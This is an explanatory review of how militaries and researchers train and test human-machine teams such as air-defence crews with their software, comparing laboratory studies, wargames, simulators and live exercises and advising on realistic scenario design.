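# Training and Testing Human-Machine Teams with Wargames and Realistic Exercises

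## Human-machine teams, wargames and exercises

A human-machine team consists of one or more people and one or more automated or AI systems that share a task and depend on each other's output. In an air-defence team, for example, software combines radar detections into tracks, one for each moving object. It labels each track (friendly aircraft, airliner, hostile missile, unknown) and recommends which ones to engage and in what order. The operators can accept a recommendation, reject it, or hold fire while they look for more evidence, but in a raid they may have only seconds to choose. The software can follow more tracks than any person, but it works only from its sensors and databases. An operator may have heard over the radio that a damaged friendly aircraft is returning without its identification signal. If nobody catches a wrong label, the crew can shoot down a friendly aircraft, as US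 Patriot missile crews did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Armed forces want to train and test crews and software together because a good crew with good software can still work badly as a team. The crew may approve everything the software produces, and so add nothing to it, or recheck everything, and so gain no speed from using it.

Definitions of human-machine teams differ on borderline cases. *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023), a study of the US military by the Atlantic Council, a think tank, defines a team as humans, machines, their interactions and the interfaces between them. It counts software with no physical body as a machine, so an air-defence crew working with software is a team, as is a pilot with a drone wingman. *Evolving LVC to Include Evaluation of Human-AI Teaming Dynamics* (Loper and Sitterle, 2023) uses a stricter definition, under which a team exists only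 if designers deliberately built the AI system to work cooperatively with people and achieve something neither could alone. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) lists several related terms, such as human-autonomy teaming, and distinguishes them largely by how much the machine does on its own.

A wargame is a structured game in which people make decisions in a conflict or crisis scenario and the consequences shape what happens next. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, every wargame needs players who decide, friction that makes deciding hard (an opponent, scarce resources, missing information), and consequences to which the players must respond. Determining those consequences is called adjudication, and can be done by an expert, a rulebook or a computer model. If a computer also makes all the decisions, the activity is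 simulation-based analysis rather than a wargame. A live exercise is practice with real people and real equipment in the field, against a simulated or role-played enemy. Participants in an exercise mostly show how well they carry out their training and procedures, while players in a wargame are free to try something else. The two can overlap, as when the NATO Joint Warfare Centre embeds wargames in exercises to make the exercises less predictable.

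Wargaming began as officer training. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) traces the modern form to two Prussian officers, von Reiswitz and his son. Their *Kriegsspiel* so impressed the chief of the Prussian General Staff in 1824 that he introduced it to the army. Other countries copied it, and the US Naval War College adopted wargaming in 1887. Admiral Nimitz told the college in 1950 that officers had played out the war with Japan so often beforehand that only the kamikaze attacks surprised them. *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025) still cites him as evidence of what simple games can teach, although he was speaking from memory and nobody measured the effect.

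### From the laboratory to real operations

Researchers can study the air-defence crew in at least six settings, which run roughly from the most controlled to the least.

| Setting | What the organisers hold fixed | What they let vary |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment | The task, the display, the software's accuracy, the length of the session | One chosen factor, and how people respond to it |
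| Tabletop wargame | The opening scenario, the forces, the time for each turn | Both sides' decisions, the discussion, often the umpires' judgement |
| Computer-assisted wargame | The same, plus the model that calculates outcomes | Both sides' decisions |
| Crewed simulator | The equipment, terrain, weather and usually the attack | The crew's actions from second to second |
| Live exercise | The place, the dates, the safety rules, a list of planned events | Weather, faults, fatigue, communications, the behaviour of both sides |
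| Real operations | Very little beyond equipment and orders | Everything else, including an enemy who is trying to win |

In a laboratory experiment, a researcher might show the software's confidence in each label to only half the participants. Everything else stays the same, so a difference between the groups probably comes from seeing this information.

A tabletop wargame leaves out most of what the operator does. The software may be represented only by the umpire saying, "Your system classifies the track as hostile." Players can still explore whether a commander would let the crew fire based on the software's classification alone, or what an opponent would do after noticing that the crew always does so. They cannot find out whether an operator would spot a wrong label among sixty right ones. Adding a computer makes the adjudication more consistent, but the game still has no operator working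 at a screen.

*A Framework for Understanding Experiments* (2008), by the US Army test specialist Richard Kass, describes crewed-simulator experiments in which a military staff receives simulated sensor data and makes decisions in real time. Kass sees two weaknesses in them. People often play differently against a computer than against a human opponent, and variation in human decisions can hide a small effect. He considers live exercises the closest to real operations, but they need working equipment and people who know how to use it, and organisers seldom run the same trial more than once. Real operations provide the most important conditions but the poorest comparisons, because nobody can repeat an operation with the software switched off.

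The order in the table is only rough. Kass points out that when two teams play the same campaign twice, too many things differ between the games to isolate the cause of a different outcome. A simulator with a scripted raid therefore gives more control than a tabletop game with two sides that play freely, even though the simulator looks far more like war.

### Live, virtual and constructive simulation

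Military trainers sort simulations by whether the people and the equipment are real. Loper and Sitterle explain the scheme with a pilot and a jet:

- **Live:** a real pilot flies a real jet on a simulated mission.
- **Virtual:** a real pilot flies a simulated jet.
- **Constructive:** a simulated pilot flies a simulated jet.

The scheme goes back to a 1991 paper by the US general Paul Gorman, who called the first category "subsistent". The only combination the scheme doesn't name is simulated people operating real equipment. Loper and Sitterle say that some call this autonomy, and their example is a competition in which an AI pilot beat an experienced human pilot in a dogfight. The example fits badly because the AI's F-16 was also simulated.

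One event can combine all three kinds. The air-defence crew sits at its own consoles in the field (live), two pilots attack from simulators at another base (virtual), and a computer generates forty drones (constructive). If the systems are linked correctly, the aircraft and drones all appear as tracks on the crew's screen. Linking them is difficult because live and virtual participants need a clock that runs in real time, while a constructive model may run faster or slower. The simulated aircraft may also perform differently from real ones, and network delays can put events in the wrong order.

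If the simulated tracks are cleaner than real radar returns, a human-machine team's software will make fewer mistakes in training than in the field, and the crew will learn to rely on it too much. Loper and Sitterle raise a different problem, with systems that keep learning after delivery. The live-virtual-constructive scheme works for software that stays fixed once trained, much as it does for other automated equipment. But if a system keeps adapting, a result may no longer apply to it a few days later.

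### Training, testing and analysis

People run wargames and exercises for training, testing and analysis, and they often confuse these purposes. Training is meant to improve the crew, and testing to show whether the system works. Analysis is meant to show whether a plan or concept would work, for example whether four batteries around a port could stop a mixed attack of drones and missiles.

The glossary of the National Academies' *The Role of Experimentation in Building Future Naval Forces* (2004) defines developmental testing as the engineering checks made while a product matures, up to certifying that it is ready for operational testing. An operational test is a formal test of a system by its intended users under conditions close to real use. Engineers would first check the air-defence software's labels against recorded radar data, and soldiers would later use the software against a realistic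 raid.

In 1966 the wargaming theorist Francis McHugh, whom the UK Ministry of Defence quotes, advised designers to aim a game mainly at giving commanders either experience in making decisions or information for making them. Most games do a little of both, which becomes a problem when the two purposes call for different design choices.

Suppose the crew keeps accepting the software's wrong labels on slow, low-flying tracks. A good instructor stops the exercise, explains the mistake, and runs three more raids full of such tracks. The crew improves, but the event no longer gives a fair estimate of the software's error rate, because the instructor changed both the crew and the mix of targets. A tester would have said nothing and let the crew keep making the mistake. An analyst interested mainly in the port might have left the software out and assumed that it labels nine tracks in ten correctly.

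In 2019, the US Army combined Orient Shield, an exercise with Japanese forces, with Cyber Blitz, an experiment on electronic and cyber warfare. *The Exercise-Experiment (E-E)* (Vogt, Huisingh and Zimmerman, 2021) describes how the two purposes conflicted. The planners had two main training objectives and 17 experimental ones. In an exercise, troops who do something unexpected carry on, and the controllers steer later events back on course. The experimenters needed the unit to take particular actions so that they could measure them, and they had to prompt it again when it didn't. Stopping and repeating a step is normal in an experiment, but it spoils training that is supposed to feel like war. Attitudes to failure also clashed. Experimenters push equipment until it breaks and accept that the unit may lose engagements in the process, while a commander may see those losses as a judgment of how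 well he prepared his troops.

This is one case, and Vogt and colleagues do not conclude that the Army should stop holding combined events, which it planned to continue. They recommend that a single order set the priority between the two aims before planning starts, and that one control cell run the whole event. That seems right, though setting a priority only determines which aim is compromised.

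Testing equipment and training a crew can call for different scenarios. Kass advises experimenters who bring a new capability to a large exercise to pick the scenario that gives it the best chance, because if it fails there, it would most likely fail anywhere. This makes sense for screening equipment, but it is close to the worst choice for a crew that has to learn when to overrule its software, since the crew would see the software mostly at its best.

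NATO's exercise directive, *Collective Training and Exercise* (2023), deals with the problem by having different teams collect findings on trainees' progress, unit readiness and military capabilities. Headquarters also assess their own internal organisation. Only the training and internal-assessment processes are mandatory, so an exercise can satisfy the directive without producing any finding on whether a piece of software works.

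### Three kinds of validity

Validity is a matter of what a result entitles anyone to conclude.

Internal validity is the degree to which a study shows that one thing caused another. Kass gives the example of a two-day trial in which a unit uses its old sensors on the first day and new ones on the second, and detects more targets on the second day. The new sensors may be better, or the operators may have improved with a day's practice. Giving half the operators the new sensors first, or adding a control group that keeps the old sensors on both days, would help separate the two explanations. Operational testers often lack the resources to do this. A National Academies panel noted that cost limits some naval tests to a single ship, which makes it impossible to measure how differences in crew training affect the results.

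External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, tasks and settings, including real operations. If students in a quiet room catch nearly every wrong label, that is only weak evidence that a tired crew would do the same at night during a missile attack.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure measures what it is supposed to. A researcher might, for example, use how often operators agree with the software as a measure of good judgement. But a crew that agrees 95 per cent of the time may be checking carefully and finding the software right, or it may have stopped checking. To tell which, the researcher needs cases where the software is wrong.

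Kass has no separate heading for construct validity, but his requirement that participants be able to use the new capability bears on it. He calls it almost a truism that most military experiments mainly show that the new capability was not ready. Sometimes the equipment fails, and sometimes the operators have had too little practice with it. When operators lack practice, the experiment measures their unfamiliarity with the equipment rather than what the capability can do.

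Kass recommends a series of different events because no single event can do well on every measure. Tight control makes a cause easier to isolate but makes the event less like war than free play would. Analysts might run a constructive simulation many times to find the moments that decide a battle, watch for those moments in one large exercise, then adjust the model to fit what happened and run it again. They can use the adjusted model to explore alternatives that there was no time to try in the exercise, although critics can still question its remaining assumptions.

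### What "ideal lab conditions" means

Laboratory researchers usually put internal validity first, which in practice means "ideal lab conditions". In the air-defence task, for example, a participant might see a hundred tracks, one at a time, each with a label from the software. Such conditions typically have six features.

- **Clean data.** Every track is complete and on time, and the researcher knows the true identity of each one. Real radar pictures contain gaps, duplicates and objects that nobody ever identifies.
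- **A fixed task.** The participant labels tracks and does nothing else. A real operator also answers the radio, briefs a superior and deals with a faulty console.
- **A machine of constant reliability.** The software is right, say, 80 per cent of the time from start to finish. In the field it may be nearly perfect for weeks and then fail repeatedly against a new type of drone.
- **No opponent.** Nobody studies the software's weaknesses in order to exploit them.
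- **Short sessions.** An hour is enough to learn the buttons, but too short for the boredom of a long watch or for habits that form over months.
- **Novice participants.** Students or online volunteers are cheap and plentiful, and large numbers make small effects easier to detect. Trained crews are scarce.

There is a good reason for each of these choices. If the software's accuracy drifted during the session, for example, the researcher could not tell whether the display or the drift had changed people's behaviour. But the choices also remove much of what makes the job hard, and they are common. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier review of 76 studies of human-autonomy teams, most of which took place in laboratories.

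## What laboratory experiments on human-AI teams show and leave out

In a typical experiment on human-AI teams, one person and one AI system work together on a game or a sorting task. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, searched three research databases for experiments published up to April 2025 and found 53 papers describing 54 studies. Of the studies, 29 used an experimental or simulated set-up, 17 a commercial game and 6 a game built by the researchers. The remaining two took place in an educational setting, such as students' coursework, and none took place in a working hospital, cockpit or headquarters.

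Seven of the papers dealt with aviation, the military or space, and all seven used simulations or games. In one, people played a Moon-landing game. In another, two people and an AI system hunted targets in *Arma III*, a commercial combat game. In two more, small teams photographed targets from a simulated reconnaissance aircraft.

In 34 of the 58 team set-ups, one person worked with one AI system (four papers tried two set-ups each). No team combined several people with several AI systems, though a military headquarters might well do so. In 18 studies the person's job was to accept or reject the AI system's recommendation.

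Hughes and Habli do not record how many people took part in each experiment or what they did for a living, so their count cannot show how many studies used working professionals. Their checklist for future papers also omits these details. It should probably include them, since external validity depends partly on who took part.

The studies also differ in what counts as a team. In 18 studies, the largest group, an AI system advises and a person decides, much as in air defence. In another four, the person and the AI system do the same job side by side, for example scoring goals together in the video game *Rocket League*. Hughes and Habli think that findings about one kind of team are unlikely to apply to the other. They also doubt that an AI system that only advises is more than a tool. If a team had to include a real AI teammate with abilities of its own, 25 of the 54 studies would not qualify.

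The search covered only papers with "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, so it missed research that uses another name for the same thing, such as "human-autonomy teaming".

### Introducing people to an AI teammate

*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of preparing people to work with an AI agent in a surveillance game. The participant flew one aircraft and the agent flew another, and they had four minutes to label every target on a map as neutral or hostile. The team earned extra points for identifying the weapons that hostile targets carried, but to do so an aircraft had to fly within the weapon's range and risk damage. The agent's aircraft could withstand more damage than the participant's, so it made sense to have the agent identify the weapons.

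The agent followed fixed rules. Participants could leave it on automatic, set its priorities, or steer it from point to point.

The 60 participants were students and faculty at a university, aged 18 to 39, who had all played video games. Bowers and colleagues divided them into three groups of 20, balanced for gaming experience, age, gender, experience with AI and general trust in technology. The documentation group read a six-page description of the agent, based on the "model cards" that developers publish to describe machine-learning models. The practice group flew a training round with the agent. The control group learned only how to give the agent commands. The documentation and control groups also flew a training round, but without the agent, so all three groups had the same amount of flying practice. Everyone then played the same four maps.

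Bowers and colleagues expected the two prepared groups to score higher, understand the agent better and find the work easier. Scores and understanding came out as follows:

| Group | Average score per round | Standard deviation | Quiz on the agent's behaviour (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,275 | 236 | 1.50 |
| Documentation | 1,287 | 140 | 1.85 |
| Practice | 1,295 | 253 | 1.84 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced them. The practice group also reported more effort and frustration than the others.

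The groups did play differently. Both prepared groups sent the agent after ordinary targets less often than the control group, and after weapons more often. The difference for targets was the study's clearest result. If preparation had no effect, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The documentation group also steered the agent directly more often, while the practice group was more willing to leave it in automatic mode. In interviews, six people from the documentation and control groups said they had avoided automatic mode because they didn't understand it and didn't want to experiment once the rounds counted.

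Since the maps, the agent and the flying practice were the same for everyone, the preparation is the most likely cause of these differences. Bowers and colleagues also argue, on weaker evidence, that the model card made people too cautious to reach the highest scores. Many readers of the card left all the dangerous work to the agent and finished with about 1,300 points, which was safe but ruled out the bonus for finishing early. The argument fits the scoring rules, but the evidence for it is that the documentation group's scores varied less, and that difference was not significant. The same group also had the highest scores in the final round. The researchers ran more than a dozen statistical tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, so the weaker positive results need repeating as well.

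The differences in strategy were largest in the first two rounds. By the last two, after eight minutes of play, the control group had started to work out on its own that the agent should go after the weapons, which was part of what the others had learned beforehand. The head start may matter to a crew that receives new software just before an operation, but much less to one that has used it for months.

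Seven participants steered the agent so closely that they neglected their own aircraft, and some of them lost the round. The participants were people who play video games, so the study doesn't show whether trained aircrew would do the same. The stakes were also low. Bowers and colleagues are interested in work where mistakes can injure or kill, but their participants were playing for a 25 per cent bonus that went to the top fifth.

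### Which AI partners people prefer

A team can also fail because its human members dislike the software and stop using it. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which AI partners people would like, using the cooperative card game Hanabi (*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*). Players stack cards in the right order for a maximum of 25 points. They cannot see their own cards and may communicate only through a small set of hints, so they have to judge a partner almost entirely by its moves.

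The researchers first had AI players, or bots, play one another, with 125 games for each pairing. This let them measure each bot's behaviour without human players, including its average score with unfamiliar partners, the variety of its moves and how often it made obvious mistakes. They then chose eight bots to play with people.

Each of the 241 participants played four games with one bot and four with another. Siu and colleagues chose the bots and their order at random and didn't tell participants which bots they were playing with. After each set of four games, participants rated statements about the bot, including one about whether they trusted it to do the right thing. The researchers added up six of the answers to get a teamwork rating from 0 to 35.

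The rating had surprisingly little to do with how well people scored with the bot. The correlation was 0.35 (0 means no linear relationship, 1 a perfect one). It fell to 0.20 when the researchers left out a bot that moved at random, which means the score then accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings.

Two bots called Other-Play and Any-Play had done best with unfamiliar AI partners, averaging about 16 points, but people gave them low ratings. At least in this game, cooperating well with unfamiliar bots did not make a bot appeal to people, although some AI researchers had assumed it would.

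Participants seem to have disliked the bots' obvious mistakes. They could press a button whenever a bot's move looked questionable. In 43 per cent of the card plays they flagged, the bot already had enough information to tell that the card was unplayable. Such plays were rare in games with only bots.

Random assignment makes it safe to attribute the differences in ratings to the bots rather than to the people who happened to play with them. It is much harder to tell which feature of the bots was responsible, because there were only seven, excluding the random one, and they differed in many ways at once. Siu and colleagues write that a one-point rise in the percentage of moves that throw away a playable card "causes" a nine-point drop in the rating, but their data show only that bots which did this more often had lower ratings. To test whether this causes lower ratings, they could make one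 bot throw away more playable cards and leave the rest of its play unchanged.

The researchers are more careful about applying the results to other tasks. For example, bots with more varied moves tended to get higher ratings, but the researchers point out that people in a factory might want a machine that always does the same thing. Preference is also different from appropriate reliance, which means accepting the machine's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Participants never had to decide whether to overrule a bot, so the study cannot show whether they would have caught its mistakes in time to prevent them.

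### Fighter pilots in a simulator

A person who sees one automated aid make a mistake may lose trust in the reliable aids next to it. Researchers call this the pull-down effect, or contagion. For example, a pilot who commands several drones might stop using the others after a fault in one. Mator and Piper, in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, trace the finding to a 2009 study by Keller and Rice. Their slides describe a project to test whether the effect also occurs in experienced fighter pilots, since earlier research had relied on undergraduates.

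Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues tested 13 fighter pilots, some retired and some still flying, in an immersive cockpit simulator (Dolan, 2024, *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*). Each pilot flew six scenarios with four drones and, at the end of each, chose one drone to strike a ground target.

In four of the scenarios, one drone lagged behind the formation and then corrected itself. Mator and Piper explain that if a pilot did not report the error within 20 seconds, a controller pointed it out over the headset. Otherwise, a pilot who missed the error could have seemed to still trust the drones. After each scenario, pilots rated their trust in the drones and their mental effort.

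Sometimes all four drones had the same name, "SNAKE" or "LION", and sometimes there were two of each. The researchers wanted to know whether pilots would distrust only drones of the same type as the faulty one.

The pilots' trust in the reliable drones did not fall significantly, and the names made no difference, but the faulty drone demanded more mental effort. Dolan suggests that the pilots' expertise helped them judge each drone separately. That is plausible, but nobody without flying experience did the same task. The simulator study also differed from the earlier research in its participants, its task and the kind of error. Testing students in the same simulator, or pilots on the original laboratory task, would help to show which difference mattered.

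The error was also mild. A drone that briefly falls behind gives a pilot little reason to doubt the others, but one that attacked the wrong building might raise such doubts. With only 13 pilots, the study could not rule out a modest pull-down effect. Lyons told Dolan that other researchers needed to repeat the study with different people and in different fields.

Even a very good simulator leaves out some of the strain of flying. According to *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation*, real and simulated combat missions produce similar levels of the stress hormone cortisol, but pilots feel more anxious in real flight than in a matching simulator scenario. The pilot study could not address how this difference affects their trust in drones.

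### The case for the laboratory

The pilot study was more realistic than either game, but it leaves more explanations open. Laboratory experiments can rule some of them out, which is the best argument for running them. Suppose the Air Force found that squadrons that had read the manual for a new AI system used it better in an exercise. Those squadrons may simply be more diligent. In a laboratory, the researcher can decide at random who reads the manual. Diligent people will then tend to spread evenly across the groups, as will people with any other trait, including traits nobody thought to measure.

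Laboratory studies can also collect a lot of data quickly and cheaply. Bowers and colleagues' participants played 240 rounds in total, which comes to only 16 hours of flying. Siu and colleagues' participants played more than 1,900 games and could each earn at most $30, so their total pay cannot have been much more than $7,000.

Low cost makes laboratory experiments easier to repeat and build on, which researchers seldom get the chance to do with a large exercise. In an earlier Hanabi experiment by Siu and others, people gave poor ratings to Other-Play, a bot that had learned the game by itself. That left open whether people would ever prefer such a bot to one with hand-written rules. The new study tested more bots and found that people did prefer some of the self-taught ones. Bowers and colleagues have published their game and data, so another team could run the same comparison with military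 aircrew or a less reliable agent.

Laboratory control also lets researchers take measurements that would ruin a live exercise. Bowers and colleagues paused the game three times in every round to check what participants had noticed, asking where both aircraft were and how much damage they had taken.

An artificial setting is a smaller problem when the aim is to test a general claim. For example, a card game is a fair way to test the claim that people always prefer the AI partner that helps them score the most points, since one counterexample would disprove it. Researchers can also discover effects in the laboratory and then look for them elsewhere. Lyons and his colleagues knew to check for the pull-down effect because laboratory researchers had already found it. Laboratory results are much less useful for predicting how large an effect will be among other people doing a different job.

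An experiment can be both realistic and controlled. The study of pilots had real operators and an immersive cockpit, but its scenarios were scripted, and every pilot flew with both reliable and faulty drones. With enough pilots, the researchers could also have given half of them a different kind of training. But pilots' time is scarce, which may limit such studies more than any conflict between realism and control.

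### Calls for evidence from operations

Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) concluded in *Trusted Partners*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that research on trust between people and machines took place mostly under closely controlled laboratory conditions. They called for more research under operational conditions. They worried that trust developed in a predictable setting might not last when the team moved to a changing one or when new people and machines joined.

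Konaev and colleagues also thought that the US military paid too little attention to trust. In its 2020 research budget, only 18 of 789 items related to autonomy and 11 of 287 items related to AI mentioned "trust". The researchers acknowledge that many other items covered related subjects, such as reliability and explainability. The count was therefore a rough measure even then, and it is now too old to show what the military funds.

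The CSET report's point about laboratories has held up better. The studies that Hughes and Habli collected run to April 2025, four years after the report, and come almost entirely from simulations and games. Their collection omits the fighter-pilot study, which meets part of CSET's request by using real operators and a realistic task. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) also examines trust and attention in a military setting, a fighter cockpit in which an autopilot manoeuvres the aircraft while the pilot does other work. But a simulator with scripted faults is still very different from a real operation.

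Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan make a broader complaint in *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They argue that most tests of AI models use clean data and clear tasks with easily measured answers, while military decisions involve uncertainty and an enemy who hides his intentions. Searching a large online collection of research papers, they found that the number of studies testing language models in this way grew from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025. Only about 2 per cent dealt with defence, and most of those were about cyberattacks or biosecurity.

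Two per cent of the 2025 figure would still be about 160 papers. The narrow choice of subjects seems a more serious problem than the percentage. CSIS also has a stake in the matter, since the article announces a CSIS project to build military tests for AI.

Jensen and Atalan mainly criticise tests of models without a human user, so their argument does not apply directly to experiments on teams, but their remedy does. They want military organisations to measure, for example, the time a system saves, the errors it prevents and how reliable it is when information is uncertain. They propose "uplift studies", in which people do the same task with and without AI assistance.

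The proposal is still for a controlled experiment, which CSIS compares to a randomised trial in medicine. It keeps the laboratory's main method but applies it to more realistic tasks, with measures that commanders care about. None of the three experiments above would qualify, because everyone in the surveillance game had the agent during the scored rounds, every Hanabi player had a bot and every pilot had drones. These studies can help people choose between bots or ways of preparing a crew, but they can't show whether the participants would have done better without the AI.

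Researchers also need to choose measures carefully, because a study that measured only time saved would overrate a crew that had stopped checking its software. CSIS recognises that faster answers are not always better, and its list of measures includes errors as well as time.

Jensen and Atalan want the comparisons made in controlled wargames and other realistic settings, with several actors and with systems that partly fail. Kass's warning about playing the same campaign twice would apply there, since the enemy might play better in one game than in the other.

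## Designing a realistic scenario

Jensen and Atalan propose comparing teams in realistic settings, which someone must first design. No designer can reproduce everything about an air-defence post under attack, and Loper and Sitterle point out that nobody can test every state that a team of people and AI systems might get into. A sensible approach is to start from the decision that the crew should practise and add only what they need to practise it.

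### Working back from the decision

A scenario needs a more specific brief than "practise air defence". For example, players might have less than a minute to decide whether to fire at a track that the software labels hostile but another source suggests is friendly. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Serious Games* (2019), a journal issue from a US defence research centre, describes a surveillance game whose designers first asked what information people needed for their decisions, then worked out what the sensors had to deliver. Developers often work in the opposite order, building the sensor first and assuming that somebody will find the data useful.

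The scenario then needs a situation in which the crew cannot avoid the decision. Suppose a damaged friendly aircraft returns to the port without its identification signal, on a course that hostile missiles have just used. Its radio must have failed too, because otherwise the crew could simply call the pilot. *Integrating Intermediate Force Capabilities into Wargames*, by researchers at the US policy institute RAND, gives similar advice about games that include ways of applying force short of killing. It suggests situations involving civilians, hostages or a nuclear power plant, where players have a reason to hold back. It also warns that players may lose interest in a scenario that merely shows off the technology.

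The designer can then write the injects, the events that organisers introduce during the exercise. Each one needs a trigger, a sender, a channel, exact wording and a written fallback in case the crew does something unexpected. The fallback keeps any extra prompts, like those at Orient Shield, the same for every crew. A trigger can be a clock time or an event. Clock times are easier to run, but a slow crew may then get a call about an aircraft it hasn't noticed yet.

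The designer also has to decide how to distribute the information. In this case, the umpires know that the aircraft is friendly, while the software has only the aircraft's speed, its course and the missing signal. A neighbouring base heard from the pilot before his radio failed, and the crew can telephone that base. This last detail matters most because if nobody within reach had the information, a crew that fired would be unlucky rather than careless, and the umpires could not use the inject to tell good crews from bad ones.

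A scenario needs a method of adjudicating outcomes, which may involve chance. Suppose the rules give each interceptor an 80 per cent chance of destroying a missile. If a crew correctly fires one interceptor, the missile will still get through one time in five. That result should stand, because dealing with consequences is part of the game, but the assessors should score the decision on what the crew could have known at the time.

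Finally, every inject should call for a behaviour that can be observed. An observer can't score "stays sceptical of the software" but can record whether the operator telephoned the neighbouring base before firing, and how long it took. The designer should set the standard beforehand, or assessors may be tempted to treat whatever worked as correct. Players can also exploit a careless scoring rule, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory calls "gaming the game". If a telephone call always earned full marks, players could guarantee their score by telephoning about every track, but the delay might let a missile through.

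### Physical and psychological fidelity

Fidelity is how closely an exercise matches real work. Physical fidelity concerns the equipment and surroundings, such as the console, the headset and generator noise. Psychological fidelity concerns the decisions and pressures the exercise creates. An exercise with an exact copy of the console has little psychological fidelity if every label is correct and nobody is in a hurry. Psychological fidelity may be high even when four people have only a paper map, if they must respond to an ambiguous report within thirty seconds.

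Strike Group Defender, a video game that teaches US Navy sailors to defend ships against cruise missiles, deliberately has little physical fidelity. MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed it with Pipeworks, a commercial games company. A fast, low-flying missile can hit a ship less than a minute after appearing over the horizon. The crew can shoot it down, jam its sensor or lure it away with a decoy, but each method works better against some missiles than others. Even matching five countermeasures to five missiles, one each, allows 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 combinations, and perhaps only a few of them will save the ship.

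The designers kept this problem and simplified nearly everything around it. The missiles are invented. One, the Moth Missile, homes in on heat, and a flare can distract it. The screen does not copy any real console, and the player controls all the defences and steers the ships, which no single sailor does. The designers supposed that sailors who understood the whole defence would do their own part of it better. This is a plausible assumption about training rather than a result.

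Leaving out physical detail has practical advantages. A scenario usually lasts a few minutes and runs in a web browser, so a sailor can try again at once after a mistake, even at sea. Instructors can change the type, timing and direction of the missiles, or have the game randomise timing and direction, so that players cannot just memorise the answers. Because the missiles are fictional, the game needs no classified data, but the Navy can substitute realistic, classified versions by changing an input file.

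More physical fidelity may therefore fail to improve learning because it takes time and money that could have gone to more practice. It can also hinder beginners. Someone who has to learn forty switches before making a first decision will make fewer decisions that day and may not notice which features of the situation mattered. MIT Lincoln Laboratory recommends keeping the important features of a situation and cutting the rest. The laboratory also combines many short games with longer, more detailed exercises.

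The argument has limits, because how much physical detail an exercise needs depends on which details the trainee uses to decide. If the skill is finding a switch in the dark or telling a faint radar return from clutter, the switch or the radar picture has to be right. Simulated tracks that are too clean remain a problem even if the rest of the exercise can safely be simple.

The evidence that Strike Group Defender teaches ship defence is also thin. In a tournament at the laboratory, 140 players completed nearly 3,000 games in about 100 hours, or roughly two minutes a game. One of the best players, a graphic artist, reported finally understanding the concepts after illustrating them for years. The designers count such remarks as support for the game's educational value, but this evidence shows only that people played willingly and felt they had learned something. A stronger test would be to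 train some sailors on the game and others on a replica console at the same cost, then compare how both groups perform on real equipment.

The game also gives designers a record of every action, including how quickly players react, how many countermeasures they use and how far they depart from the recommended tactics. Engineers can connect a new decision aid to the game and watch sailors use it before anyone installs it on a ship. Sailors can also see how unfamiliar jammers and decoys work. The laboratory's researchers worried that sailors would otherwise neglect these in favour of older weapons they understood.

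### Relevance and realism

A NATO research group on wargaming has a rule that games should be realistic but not real, and it distinguishes relevance from realism. In the air-defence scenario, the exact position of every crane in the port would add realism, but it is irrelevant to the decision to fire. The Moth Missile is relevant even though it does not exist, because a player has to work out what it is homing in on and respond.

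A scenario based on a current crisis can also cause problems. Players may dispute the politics, object that a certain unit is stationed elsewhere, or hold back because they know secret information. Setting the game in an invented country avoids many of these problems, but players will know less about the place than they would about a real one, and may treat the game as a puzzle.

Army researchers made a similar choice when they built ARL Battlespace, a networked wargame for teams of people and AI agents. Hung, Hare and colleagues (2022), in *Final Report of DEVCOM ARL Director's Future Ventures (FY21)*, explain that they left out local terrain to concentrate on complex decisions. Another Army test-bed includes roads, foliage and elevation, which suits a platoon commander planning a route, but they argue that it gives an AI system fewer chances to learn about cooperation and deception. Their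 main concern is teaching AI agents, so their argument only indirectly supports simplifying human training. But people also have limited time to practise, and planning routes leaves them less time to work out whether the enemy is deceiving them.

### Adding the friction that laboratory tasks leave out

**Late or contradictory data.** Organisers can delay one radar's data by twenty seconds, so that a single aircraft appears in two places. In a tabletop game, the umpire can give players the enemy's position from a turn or two ago, an idea that Breaking Defense's *Simulating A Super Brain* (2019) reports from a conference at the US Army War College. Organisers can also have two sources send contradictory reports, as long as the crew has some way to find out which is wrong.

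Controllers can jam the links between players, cutting off radio or text messages. Losing one message in three is often a harder test than losing them all, because a crew that receives nothing knows that something is wrong.

**Deception.** The simplest way to deceive players, also from the War College conference, is to send them false messages as if an enemy had hacked their network. The scenarios for ARL Battlespace include a man-in-the-middle attack, in which an enemy secretly intercepts messages between two parties, and a honeypot, a decoy meant to attract an attacker. A human opponent can be more inventive than any script, and Strike Group Defender has a mode in which one player controls the missiles while the others defend. But an opponent who chooses their own moves will not give every crew the same test.

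A chess clock creates enough time pressure for a tabletop game. In a simulator, the speed of incoming missiles sets the deadline, which is better because the crew can see why the deadline exists.

**Fatigue.** Players need to be actually tired, because telling them to imagine it achieves very little. Organisers therefore have to schedule the important inject late in a long watch, preferably at night and after uneventful hours. They also have to run the same inject with a rested crew for comparison and limit how long people may stay awake. These requirements make fatigue one of the most expensive frictions to produce.

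**Unclear orders.** The designer can write an order with goals that can conflict, such as "protect the port and avoid unnecessary engagements", and make the superior slow to answer questions. It helps to show the order to several officers beforehand to check that they interpret it differently.

**Unfamiliar colleagues.** Organisers can replace one member of the crew just before the exercise, or put the players in separate rooms so that they know one another only by voice. In an early tournament with the game that became Strike Group Defender, teams that had practised more and teams whose members had clear roles did markedly better. These were informal observations of eight teams of engineers, but they suggest that an exercise would test a crew of strangers differently from an established crew.

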